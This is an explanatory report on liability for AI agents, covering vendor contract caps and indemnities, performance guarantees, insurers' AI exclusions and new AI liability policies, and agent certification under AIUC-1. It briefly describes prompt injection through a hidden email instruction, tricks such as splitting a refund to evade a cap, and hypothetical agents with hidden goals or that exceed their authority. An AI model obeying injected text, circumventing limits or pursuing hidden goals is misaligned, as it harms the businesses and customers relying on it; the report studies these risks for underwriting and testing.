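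A vendor is also well placed to fight a copyright claim because it chose the training data and built the filters. Its argument that training on scraped data is fair use applies regardless of who the customer is, so if it wins on fair use in one case, it can use the same argument for every other customer. Anthropic's terms let Anthropic choose the lawyers, set the strategy and negotiate a settlement, although the customer can reject a settlement that requires the customer to admit liability.

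An agent's conduct depends much more on the customer. Xu, Dai and colleagues point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly when it moves a company's live data and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. The vendor does not choose the agent's permissions and may not know how much money the agent can spend or whether the customer keeps backups.

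Suppose a vendor charges every customer $60,000 a year and considers covering wrongful payments, each of which costs $400,000. Covering a customer with a 1 per cent chance of such a loss in a year would cost the vendor an expected $4,000, about 7 per cent of the fee. For a customer with a 10 per cent chance, the expected cost would be $40,000, two-thirds of the fee. A vendor that cannot tell these customers apart faces the same adverse selection and moral hazard as an insurer.

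Vendors tend to give a different reason. Salesforce makes customers responsible for output because generative AI is inherently unpredictable. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that vendors argue rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI is probabilistic. Unpredictability is an incomplete reason, because Munich Re guarantees models' error rates even though nobody can predict their individual answers. A better reason for caution is that the vendor doesn't know how each customer uses the agent.

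Buyers complain that vendors keep control of the model while customers bear the losses. Xu and colleagues argue that because providers often disclaim consequential damages, companies keep employees in the workflow to review or approve an agent's actions, which reduces the savings from automation. Guidance in Business Law Today (2024) recommends that buyers ask for indemnities and for warranties of accuracy and performance. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) still listed accuracy warranties, liability for hallucinations and copyright indemnities among the disputed provisions.

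Buyers have the strongest case for making vendors bear losses when those losses are caused by an agent's hidden goals. A customer can limit what a purchasing agent spends, but it did not train the model and usually cannot examine the model's inner workings. If the agent secretly favours one supplier, the vendor had a better chance than the customer of discovering this before the sale. The standard terms still leave most of the resulting loss with the customer.

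### Guarantees and payment by result

Some agent vendors promise a level of performance. Intercom charges $0.99 for each customer-service enquiry that its agent, Fin, resolves, according to Sacra's *Netomi Must Prove Superior ROI*. This outcome-based pricing is a small performance guarantee, because the customer pays nothing when Fin fails to resolve an enquiry. In a case study by the payments company Stripe, Intercom said the pricing had helped build trust and focused the whole company on resolution rates.

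Intercom has added two larger promises, under the name of the Fin Million Dollar Guarantee. They define success differently:

| Promise | Who qualifies | What counts as failure | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success programme | Selected customers with over 250,000 conversations a month | A resolution rate below 65 per cent | $1 million |
| Satisfaction guarantee | New customers, within 90 days | The customer is not fully satisfied | A refund of up to $1 million |

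Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) requires at least 250 paid conversations and refunds only what the customer spent on Fin, so it doesn't compensate anyone for harm the agent caused.

The success programme puts more of Intercom's money at risk. At the list price, a customer with 250,000 conversations a month and a 65 per cent resolution rate would pay about $161,000 a month, so $1 million is roughly six months' fees. Sacra gives Fin's average resolution rate as 67 per cent across more than 7,000 customers. An average so close to the 65 per cent threshold suggests that many customers fall below it, and the cost of the guarantee will depend heavily on which customers Intercom admits to the programme.

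A smaller vendor, Richpanel, guarantees a resolution rate of 50 per cent. The customer has to supply accurate instructions and access to its tools, and must not route eligible conversations away from the agent without notice. Richpanel can refuse a claim if it shows, in good faith, that the customer's actions materially caused the shortfall. This condition is reasonable, since a customer could otherwise send the agent only the hardest questions. But it gives Richpanel a say in whether it has to pay, whereas an outside insurer would have to judge the customer's conduct independently of the vendor.

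The main weakness of these guarantees is that a resolved conversation may still contain a wrong answer. If a vendor counted a conversation as resolved whenever the customer left without asking for a human, Moffatt's exchange with the Air Canada chatbot would probably have qualified. Customers rarely complain about refunds they were not owed, so an agent that grants refunds too freely might even improve its resolution rate, and under outcome-based pricing the vendor would earn $0.99 for each mistaken refund.

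### A wrongful payout of $400,000

Suppose a retailer pays $60,000 a year for an agent that handles refunds. Over one weekend the agent misapplies the returns policy and pays customers $400,000 they were not owed. The retailer recovers nothing from the customers and turns to the vendor, whose contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, or $60,000.

The copyright indemnity is irrelevant, so the retailer has to show that the vendor broke another promise or was negligent. The vendor will point to the clauses that make the retailer responsible for checking output and supervising the agent. If the documentation warned that the agent could make mistakes, the retailer may have no claim.

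Even if the retailer proves a breach, the vendor can argue that the refunds are a consequential loss, since they arose from the retailer's decision to let the agent pay customers without approval. The retailer can fairly reply that a wrong refund is the most direct loss one could expect, at least if the vendor sold the agent specifically to issue refunds. A company that built its own refund agent on a general-purpose model would find this harder to argue.

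The possible results, before legal costs, are:

| Result | Retailer recovers | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
| No breach, or the loss is consequential | $0 | $400,000 |
| Breach of a warranty whose only remedy is a refund, with five prepaid months left | $25,000 | $375,000 |
| Breach and direct loss, with the cap in force | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| Gross negligence by the vendor, under a contract that lifts the cap for it | Up to $400,000 | The rest, if any |

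If the retailer's lawyers estimate a one-in-three chance of recovering the full $60,000, the claim is worth about $20,000, which might not cover their fees. The cap could also be lower, because it depends on what the customer paid in the 12 months before the failure. A retailer that pays $5,000 a month and suffers the loss after two payments could recover at most $10,000.

A hidden goal might not help the retailer escape the cap. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts the cap for "willful misconduct", but only if a party to the contract commits it. If the agent had overpaid refunds in pursuit of a goal its developer never intended, that would be hard to call wilful misconduct by the developer. The retailer would have to prove gross negligence instead, perhaps by showing that the developer had ignored warning signs in its own tests. If it couldn't, it would have to claim the remaining $340,000 from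 its own insurer.

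## 2024 to early 2026: AI exclusions and the first AI liability policies

The retailer whose agent paid out $400,000 in mistaken refunds probably holds several insurance policies, none of which mentions AI. Insurers call any protection such policies give against AI losses "silent cover". Between 2024 and early 2026, many insurers prepared to remove silent cover, and a few began to sell "affirmative cover", which explicitly covers losses from AI failure.

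### Older policies and AI losses

Most business policies describe the losses they cover, whatever technology causes them. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy could respond to a data breach that involves an AI system, and an errors-and-omissions policy could cover liability for faulty software. In Chubb's *AI risk manager guide*, the insurer likewise treats a chatbot's leak of personal data as a cyber incident. The retailer, however, would have trouble with every policy it is likely to hold:

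| Policy | What it usually covers | Would it pay for the refunds? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation | No, because the refunds injured nobody and damaged nothing |
| Errors and omissions | Clients' claims over mistakes in professional or technology services | Probably not, because overpaid customers don't sue |
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware and outages | Doubtful, because nobody broke in |
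| Crime | Theft and fraud | Doubtful, because nobody set out to steal |

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, describes advice to security chiefs to check how their cyber policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

Silent cover works better when a third party sues. If an accounting firm's agent gives a client wrong tax advice, the client's claim looks much like any other negligence claim. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, suggests that relying on AI may be like relying on junior staff for tax calculations. But the association also counts AI as software, which puts it within the definition of "Computer System" in its model cyber clauses. An insurer that added a broad cyber exclusion to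 a policy years ago may therefore have excluded some AI losses without intending to.

Because of this doubt, the policyholder may discover a gap in its coverage only when it makes a claim, and the insurer carries a risk it has not priced. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) points out that much of this risk depends on a few model providers. Trout and colleagues add that when AI claims arrive in several departments under different names, managers can't see the total and nobody becomes an expert in handling them.

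Insurers had this problem with hacking about twenty years ago, when they realised that standard policies were covering losses they had never priced (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). They responded with cyber exclusions and a new market in cyber policies. According to Trout and colleagues, courts then spent years interpreting ambiguous terms, mostly in property policies and other related lines of insurance.

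### How much of the exposure was silent

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents sat in silent cover, crediting the figure to another source without giving a calculation. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) repeats the figure, as does CSIS. The share would be hard to measure precisely, because Trout and colleagues also quote the view that many portfolio managers "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks". The lead author's employer arranges affirmative cover, so a high figure suits its business. Still, most of the exposure probably was silent, since affirmative policies were new, expensive and in short supply.

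Underwriters did not seem very worried. The Lloyd's Market Association collected 144 responses to a survey in mid-2025, 94 per cent of them from underwriters. Of the respondents, 45 per cent judged policyholders' risk management adequate in most cases, 37 per cent called it adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18 per cent called it inadequate. Trout and colleagues contrast the 45 per cent figure with a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The comparison is loose because the association's definition of AI was broad enough to include self-driving cars, and a company can manage a drafting tool well and still have no rules for agents.

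The survey was also small. The association analysed only four loss scenarios, and none drew more than 19 responses. For the scenario in which an AI malfunction takes down a company's systems, the percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so perhaps only eight people answered. Many respondents found the questions difficult, because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI and have few claims to learn from. The survey is therefore better evidence of underwriters' lack of knowledge than of how well their customers manage AI.

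### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most US general liability policies build. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces their wording:

| Form | Harm it excludes when generative AI is involved |
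|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the separate cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code. Verisk drew on definitions from government sources and the association of state insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", an insurance agents' trade body. Almost any current agent meets this definition because it runs on a language model. Trout and colleagues consider the definition workable for an exclusion but object that it groups agents that plan and act with programs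 that respond to a prompt and then wait for the next one.

The words "arising out of", which link the harm to the AI, may cause more disputes. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot to summarise a safety manual, a foreman misreads the summary, and scaffolding falls on a passer-by. The injury has several causes, and the forms do not specify how large a part the AI must play.

These exclusions make no difference to the retailer, because general liability insurance would not have paid for mistaken refunds anyway. An agent's financial errors are more likely to lead to claims under errors-and-omissions policies. In 2025, the insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for those policies and for directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives against claims over their decisions. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that an insurer could therefore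 refuse cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI played a part.

Berkley also defines AI much more broadly than ISO does, as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (Crawford, 2026, *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*). That would plausibly include a spam filter. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to identify content that a third party made with AI, so an accountant who accepted a forged, AI-generated invoice could lose cover without having used AI.

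CSIS also reproduces a Geneva Association table that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap in coverage, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. A crime policy, for example, is not expected to pay for defamation. The more serious finding is that some of the risks are not covered by any of the eight lines.

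### From filing to use

Like Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed AI exclusions with regulators. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed such exclusions in 2026. In April, the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

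Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found a much lower approval rate of about 41 per cent from 1 January to 21 April, but also found that regulators had rejected fewer than 1 per cent of filings, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026). Most of the remaining filings were probably still awaiting a decision, which would largely explain the lower approval rate. Regulators' reasons for objecting included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI.

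Insurers can use an approved form but don't have to. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. George Lewin-Smith, whose start-up Testudo sells cover for the resulting gaps, had predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately. In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them.

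About 40 per cent of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of a company's main policy. A company could therefore keep cover for a moderate AI loss and lose it for a very large one. That makes some sense for insurers, who worry most about large, correlated losses, but a company is also least able to bear large losses itself.

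The British insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents. In September, Beazley confirmed that its cyber and technology errors-and-omissions policies cover AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026).

In October John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI merely changes an existing risk, insurers will find it impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Brokers have an interest in keeping cover broad, but the scaffolding example suggests that Studer is right. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance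 Journal in July that courts had not yet decided a leading case on how to interpret the exclusions.

### Armilla's liability policy

Armilla, based in Toronto, is a managing general agent, which means it designs and sells policies while other insurers bear the risk. Its partnership with the insurer Chaucer began when Armilla joined a start-up programme at Lloyd's. According to Insurance Journal, the two companies first offered a product resembling a warranty, then developed a liability policy because clients wanted broader protection. They launched the policy on 30 April 2025, backed by Chaucer and other Lloyd's underwriters, and sold it to US companies first.

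Armilla assesses a model before insuring it. In the Financial Times article that Armilla reposted, its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said the company gets "comfortable with" a model's "probability of degradation" and then pays if the model degrades. Tom Graham of Chaucer said his company would decline systems it judged too prone to breakdown. Under this approach, an insurer can accept a mediocre model if its error rate is stable and the buyer knows what to expect.

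Armilla's trigger works quite differently from Munich Re's. In Armilla's example, a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. If it answers 10,000 questions a year, it now gives 1,500 wrong answers instead of 500. When a customer sues over one of them, nobody can tell whether it is one of the expected 500 or the extra 1,000. Armilla's policy pays for lawsuits, so its payment on that customer's claim depends on how accurately the chatbot answered everyone else. Munich Re avoids this problem because its payout can grow with each error above the threshold.

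The policyholder therefore needs good records of the chatbot's accuracy at the time of the error, and must agree with the insurer on how to measure it. Otherwise, if accuracy fell to 85 per cent on questions about refunds but stayed at 95 per cent overall, each side could choose the figure that suited it.

Armilla describes the trigger more broadly than the Financial Times, which reported that a mistake would not be enough on its own. Armilla's launch announcement (2025) includes an AI system's failure "to perform as intended", as well as hallucinations and errors that lead to damages. The difference matters if an agent has a hidden goal. Suppose a purchasing agent has secretly favoured one supplier since before Armilla assessed the agent, and a rejected supplier sues. The trigger reported by the Financial Times would not apply because the agent's performance has not declined, but the one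 in Armilla's announcement might, because the agent is not performing as its owner intended.

In early 2026, Armilla raised its maximum limit to $25 million per organisation, according to FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M as Traditional Insurers Retreat* (2026). The extended policy expressly covers claims that arise when agents make incorrect decisions, use tools improperly or fail to escalate a problem correctly. It also covers damage to other people's property, data leaks that don't involve a break-in, and some regulatory fines. Each policy comes with a certification of the AI system and a risk report.

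The retailer would still gain little, because the listed coverage is for claims by third parties and regulators. Policies written for agents that exceed their authority, such as Cowbell's, came later in 2026.

In February 2026, Chaucer and Armilla combined their products under the name Vanguard AI (Araullo, 2026, *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage as reinsurers struggle*). Chaucer's part covers break-ins, ransomware, outages and technology services, with cyber limits of $10 million. Armilla's part covers AI liability, with limits of $25 million or more. Rules agreed in advance determine which policy responds when a loss involves both.

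Such rules could prevent a common dispute. Suppose an attacker sends an insurance broker's agent an email with hidden instructions, and the agent forwards clients' medical records. If the broker has separate cyber and AI policies, the cyber insurer could blame the agent's poor judgement while the AI insurer blames the attacker, and the broker might wait months while they argue. With allocation rules, the broker would know beforehand which policy to claim on, although somebody would still have to establish what happened.

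### Rival policies

Two rival products differ from Armilla's mainly in which customers they accept:

| | Armilla | Testudo | AXA XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate liability policy | Separate liability policy | Addition to a cyber policy |
| Accepts | Companies that sell or use AI | Companies that use vendors' generative AI | Companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models |
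| Declines | Systems too prone to breakdown | AI developers, and vendors that customise models | Companies that only use services such as ChatGPT |
| Main cover | Claims over underperforming AI, including agents | Claims over errors, defamation, copyright, injury, property damage and data leaks | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act |

Testudo and AXA XL have nearly opposite customers. According to Big "I", Testudo declines to insure developers because technology errors-and-omissions insurance already covers them. CSIS suggests that a product like AXA XL's is easier to underwrite because a company that controls its model can show the insurer how it trained and tested the model. A retailer that rents an agent from a vendor usually can't provide that information.

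Testudo's policy covers lawsuits brought while it is in force, and the errors it insures include negligent misrepresentation. If Air Canada's chatbot had used generative AI, Testudo's policy would have fitted Moffatt's claim better than Armilla's policy, because Testudo's doesn't seem to require a fall in accuracy.

Testudo also promises to avoid invasive audits, which makes the policy quicker to buy but risks adverse selection. Two retailers may use the same vendor's agent, one with a $200 cap on refunds and the other with no cap, and look identical without an audit. An assessment like Armilla's could distinguish them only if it covered the permissions each retailer gives the agent as well as the model.

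Of these specialist sellers, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers the highest limit, up to $50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much cover as current products offer. AI developers already face losses on that scale. CSIS reports that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

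The market's total size is unclear. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report how many affirmative AI policies they have in force, what premiums they collect and how much they pay in claims. US regulators already collect such figures for cyber insurance.

### The claims record

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a paid claim under Armilla's liability policy or those of its specialist rivals. The closest example is Munich Re's admission of several small losses on a fraud model, which it insured under a performance guarantee. In October 2026, Doyle described "very limited claim activity to date". In a Gallagher survey cited by Rosanes, one in five insurance professionals said their policyholders had already suffered AI-related losses. Both statements can be true because a policyholder can suffer a loss that no policy covers.

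Lawsuits are easier to count, and sellers of AI insurance often cite them. The most popular figure comes from Testudo, which found that US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. CSIS describes the count as cumulative, so it could only rise, and it started from a low base. Patent and copyright claims were among the largest categories in the data that Insurance Journal reports. These lawsuits show that AI companies face serious legal costs, but they are poor evidence of how often a customer's agent makes an expensive mistake.

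The lack of public claims may reflect how new the policies are. Liability cases can take years, and companies often settle them in private. But without public claims, buyers can't check how an insurer applies a trigger such as "underperformance" in practice, and underwriters can't compare the losses they predicted with the losses they paid.

### Demand on paper

The Geneva Association's survey is the main evidence that companies want this insurance. Its 600 respondents make insurance decisions for businesses in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Over 90 per cent said they needed cover against generative AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it.

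Respondents were not committing to pay the increase, and 10 per cent may not buy much cover. Suppose a company pays $50,000 a year for its existing policies and would accept a 10 per cent increase, or $5,000. If variable expenses and profit take 20 per cent of the premium, $4,000 remains for claims. That covers a 1 per cent annual chance of a $400,000 loss, with nothing left for fixed costs or uncertainty. If the chance of the same loss is 10 per cent, the AI cover alone would cost at least $50,000, doubling the company's total premium. Many of the respondents who accepted a 10 per cent increase would presumably refuse one that large.

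Another reason for caution is that Munich Re's aiSure found few buyers in its early years. The exclusions may change that. A company that believes its old policies cover AI has little reason to buy another, but it may reconsider when an insurer removes that cover at renewal. The head of Munich Re's AI insurance team predicts "repurchase demand" of this kind, according to Trout and colleagues. That demand will depend on how many insurers use their exclusions, and McMullin expects some to hold back because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell.

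Customers' contracts may give vendors a stronger incentive to buy insurance. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* says that large enterprises increasingly require AI vendors to show proof of insurance before signing a contract. Armilla profits if vendors believe this, but such requirements are common in other industries. They would lead vendors to buy policies, but a vendor that buys one to close a sale may care more about having proof of insurance than about when the policy would pay out.

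## 2023 to 2026: from certified management systems to tested agents

Large companies that ask an AI vendor for proof of insurance often want a certificate as well. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), a guide from a US audit firm, buyers increasingly include AI governance in their vendor evaluations. A vendor can show every buyer the same certificate. Its value depends on what the certifier examined, which until 2025 was usually the vendor rather than its agent.

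### Process, control and test

Suppose the vendor of a retailer's refund agent promises that the agent cannot refund more than $200 without an employee's approval. A certifier could support that promise with three kinds of evidence:

| What the certifier attests | What the certifier examines | What the certifier might find |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor follows a process | Policies, minutes and records of reviews | The vendor has assessed the risk of wrongful refunds and put somebody in charge of it |
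| A control exists | Code, settings and logs | The payment software rejects any refund above $200 |
| The agent passed a test | The results of attempts to make it fail | Testers asked for larger refunds and did not get them |

A vendor can do well on one kind of evidence and badly on another. Suppose an agent's refund cap applies to each refund rather than each order, and a customer persuades the agent to refund a $1,000 order in five payments of $200. The vendor followed its process and the payment software worked as designed, but the customer still received the full $1,000. A tester would have passed the agent unless they thought to try this trick, whereas an auditor reading the settings might have noticed that the cap didn't limit the total per order.

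Most business buyers already know SOC 2, a report in which a licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). But the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover the risks specific to agents. These include unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

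### One hallucination, four documents

Suppose the refund agent tells customers they have 90 days to return goods when they have only 30. Four documents often cited by AI vendors differ widely in how they address such a hallucination.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Zeltser notes that it offers no direct path to a certificate. NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI calls hallucination "confabulation" and suggests ways to look for it, such as checking the sources a model cites. A vendor that took this advice might well catch the 90-day error. But the framework does not require an outside check, so a vendor's claim to follow it is only the vendor's own word.

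ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. Accredited bodies certify companies against it. Vendors themselves must identify hallucination as a risk and decide how to treat it. They must also plan how to verify their systems, but they choose the tests and the acceptable error rate. An auditor could certify a company after seeing a complete list of risks and minutes showing that the company accepted a 5 per cent error rate, without testing the agent's answers.

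Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits companies against AIUC-1, says ISO/IEC 42001 "does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards actually work". Sensiba has a commercial interest in the competing certificate, but its description is accurate. ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful because a vendor that changes its agents every month needs a reliable routine for reviewing them, which an old test score can't replace.

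The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation, runs a public register called STAR, in which cloud and AI providers document their security and privacy controls. Its AI programme, STAR for AI, is based on a list of controls called the AI Controls Matrix, and the register also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The retailer could learn from a STAR entry that the vendor's software checks the agent's answers against the current returns policy before sending them. That is more specific than a certificate for a management system, but the retailer still wouldn't know how often that check misses an error. Some entries are only self-assessments, while others rest on an outside audit.

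AIUC-1 requires outside tests of the agent and safeguards against hallucination. The company must draw up a risk taxonomy, a list of the kinds of failure that matter for its product, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists hallucinated outputs among the required categories. A tester could ask the agent about returns in a thousand different ways and compare its answers with the retailer's policy. If 20 answers were wrong, the retailer would have an outside estimate of 2 per cent for the agent's observable error rate on similar questions.

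### Inside AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) groups the requirements of AIUC-1 into six domains. Schellman describes what each covers, and the right-hand column applies them to the refund agent:

| Domain | Example of a question about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Can a customer get the agent to reveal somebody else's address? |
| Security | Does the agent obey instructions hidden in a customer's email? |
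| Safety | Does it give harmful or abusive replies? |
| Reliability | Does it invent return periods or make refunds it shouldn't? |
| Accountability | Who is responsible for it, and what is the plan if it fails? |
| Society | Could somebody misuse it, for instance to help with a cyberattack? |

Some requirements are mandatory and others optional. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* counts 49 controls in the January 2026 version, while Zeltser counts more than 50. AIUC reviews the standard every quarter, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that tests AI security. The January 2026 revision clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents. Frequent revisions help the standard keep up with the technology, but two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements.

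Certification starts with deciding which agents to assess. Schellman says companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest. AIUC's staff then look for gaps between the vendor's practice and the standard, and help the vendor close them. Next, AIUC tests the agent against attacks and other failures, and an accredited auditor examines the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

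The auditor reviews policies and technical documents. Sensiba adds that the auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs, so a written promise to cap refunds should not be enough. The standards organisation BSI, also an auditor, calls its part an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). But the depth of the evidence varies by domain. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society, where compliance is a matter of judgement.

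The vendor must repeat the audit every year and the technical tests at least every three months. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly test results.

### Testing a refund agent's tool calls

Two requirements in the reliability domain, D003 and D004, concern tool calls, the commands through which an agent uses other software. The refund agent might have one tool for looking up orders and another for sending money. D003 requires safeguards that restrict unsafe tool calls. D004, which myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* reproduces, is mandatory and requires outside experts to test the calls at least every three months. It names three kinds of failure:

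| Failure named in D004 | A safeguard that might satisfy D003 | How a tester might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Executing unauthorised actions | The payment software limits refunds to $200 per order | Ask for $1,000 in five payments |
| Accessing restricted information | The lookup tool returns only the customer's own orders | Pretend to be the customer's husband and ask for her order history |
| Making decisions beyond the intended scope | The agent must pass requests for exceptions to an employee | Plead illness and ask the agent to accept a late return |

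Suppose the tester makes 200 attempts of each kind. Six (3 per cent) produce refunds above the limit, none reveals restricted information, and 14 (7 per cent) persuade the agent to grant an exception itself. By the rule of thumb for cases when no attempt succeeds, the true rate for restricted information is probably below 1.5 per cent, if the agent behaves in tests as it does at work.

Under D004, the tester's report must include the risks tested, the methods, the findings and a timetable for repairs. The myctrl.tools copy does not set a maximum number of successful attacks. On that wording, a vendor could satisfy D004 even after 20 successful attacks on its agent, if it had a credible repair plan. AIUC may apply a stricter threshold before it issues a certificate. A fixed limit would have a drawback, because a tester could help a vendor meet it by choosing easy attacks.

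A buyer should therefore take "passed" to mean that outsiders tested the agent and the vendor responded to what they found. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from Intercom, the vendor receives the certificate along with an audit report that contains the details. A retailer that sees only the certificate will not know whether the agent resisted every attack or failed 20 times before the vendor fixed it.

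If the vendor repairs the agent by teaching it to refuse the six requests that produced excessive refunds, the agent will probably pass a retest that repeats the same 200 attempts. But a customer who words the request differently might still get an excessive refund. The vendor has better evidence that the repair worked in general if the tester writes 200 new attempts and none succeeds.

Most customers will never try to trick the agent, so a 3 per cent success rate for attacks doesn't mean that 3 per cent of refunds will be wrong. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it or post it online, so a rare weakness could still be expensive. An underwriter would need to know how many people attack the agent, how often they repeat a successful attack and how much each success costs.

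### What the vendor leaves out, and what changes later

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", according to Zeltser. So the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agents to certify, and which tools, data and uses to include. Suppose the vendor certifies its refund agent with the $200 limit switched on, and the retailer then switches the limit off to save its employees time. The certificate is still genuine, but nobody has tested the agent without the limit.

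An audit's scope has to be limited, since a certifier could hardly test every combination of tools that a customer might connect. But buyers may overlook the limits. A vendor with one safe agent and one unsafe agent could get only the safe one certified and still advertise itself as an AIUC-1 certified company. Zeltser tells buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the scope refers only to "the agent", he says, the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

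Even a well-defined scope can go out of date. Suppose a vendor changes the model behind its agent every month and has one outside test each quarter. If each test covers only the model then in use, outsiders test four of the year's 12 versions, and customers use the other eight without an outside test.

AIUC-1 partly addresses this problem. According to CompliancePoint, it requires internal testing before deployment when a change to the system needs formal review or approval. These tests should catch some faults, but the vendor runs them itself and could avoid them by classing a new model as a routine update. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) accepts that agents may get worse after they go into use. Its *Response to Consultation* endorsed a report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, which discussed performance degradation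 and dependence on third parties. Quarterly tests still protect against such changes better than a yearly audit alone.

### The ElevenLabs policy

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that intellectual property risks made customers hesitate when GitHub launched its coding assistant, Copilot. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, later eased much of that worry with a copyright indemnity. Kvist expects agents to create larger liabilities because their vendors promise to do the work for the customer. According to Insurance Journal, AIUC planned from the start to combine a standard, audits and insurance, and called its standard, AIUC-1, "SOC-2 for AI agents".

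In February 2026, AIUC announced a policy for ElevenLabs, whose platform businesses use to build voice agents. The policy followed more than 5,000 simulated attacks on ElevenLabs' technology. It covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leakage, and established insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). AIUC's "world's first" claim is questionable because Armilla had launched its AI liability policy in April 2025. The claim is more plausible if it means the first policy written specifically for an agent.

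The limit on ElevenLabs' policy does not appear to be public. AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer, but ElevenLabs may have bought much less. The payout also depends on the deductible and the full wording of the trigger. If a voice agent quotes a price that doesn't exist and a customer relies on it, the loss clearly results from a hallucination. If the agent has the correct returns policy but misapplies it and refunds $400,000, an insurer could argue that the loss came from a bad decision, not a hallucination, because the agent stated nothing false. Data leakage is easier to recognise, although an ordinary cyber policy might already cover it.

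AIUC may have used the results of the 5,000 attacks to set the premium, but an outsider cannot judge the risk without knowing how many attacks succeeded and what they involved. If every attack had failed, the rule of thumb would put the true success rate below 0.06 per cent. But if the testers divided the attacks equally among ten kinds, each kind would have had only 500 attempts, and the limit for each would be 0.6 per cent. Neither limit would apply to a kind of attack that the testers left out.

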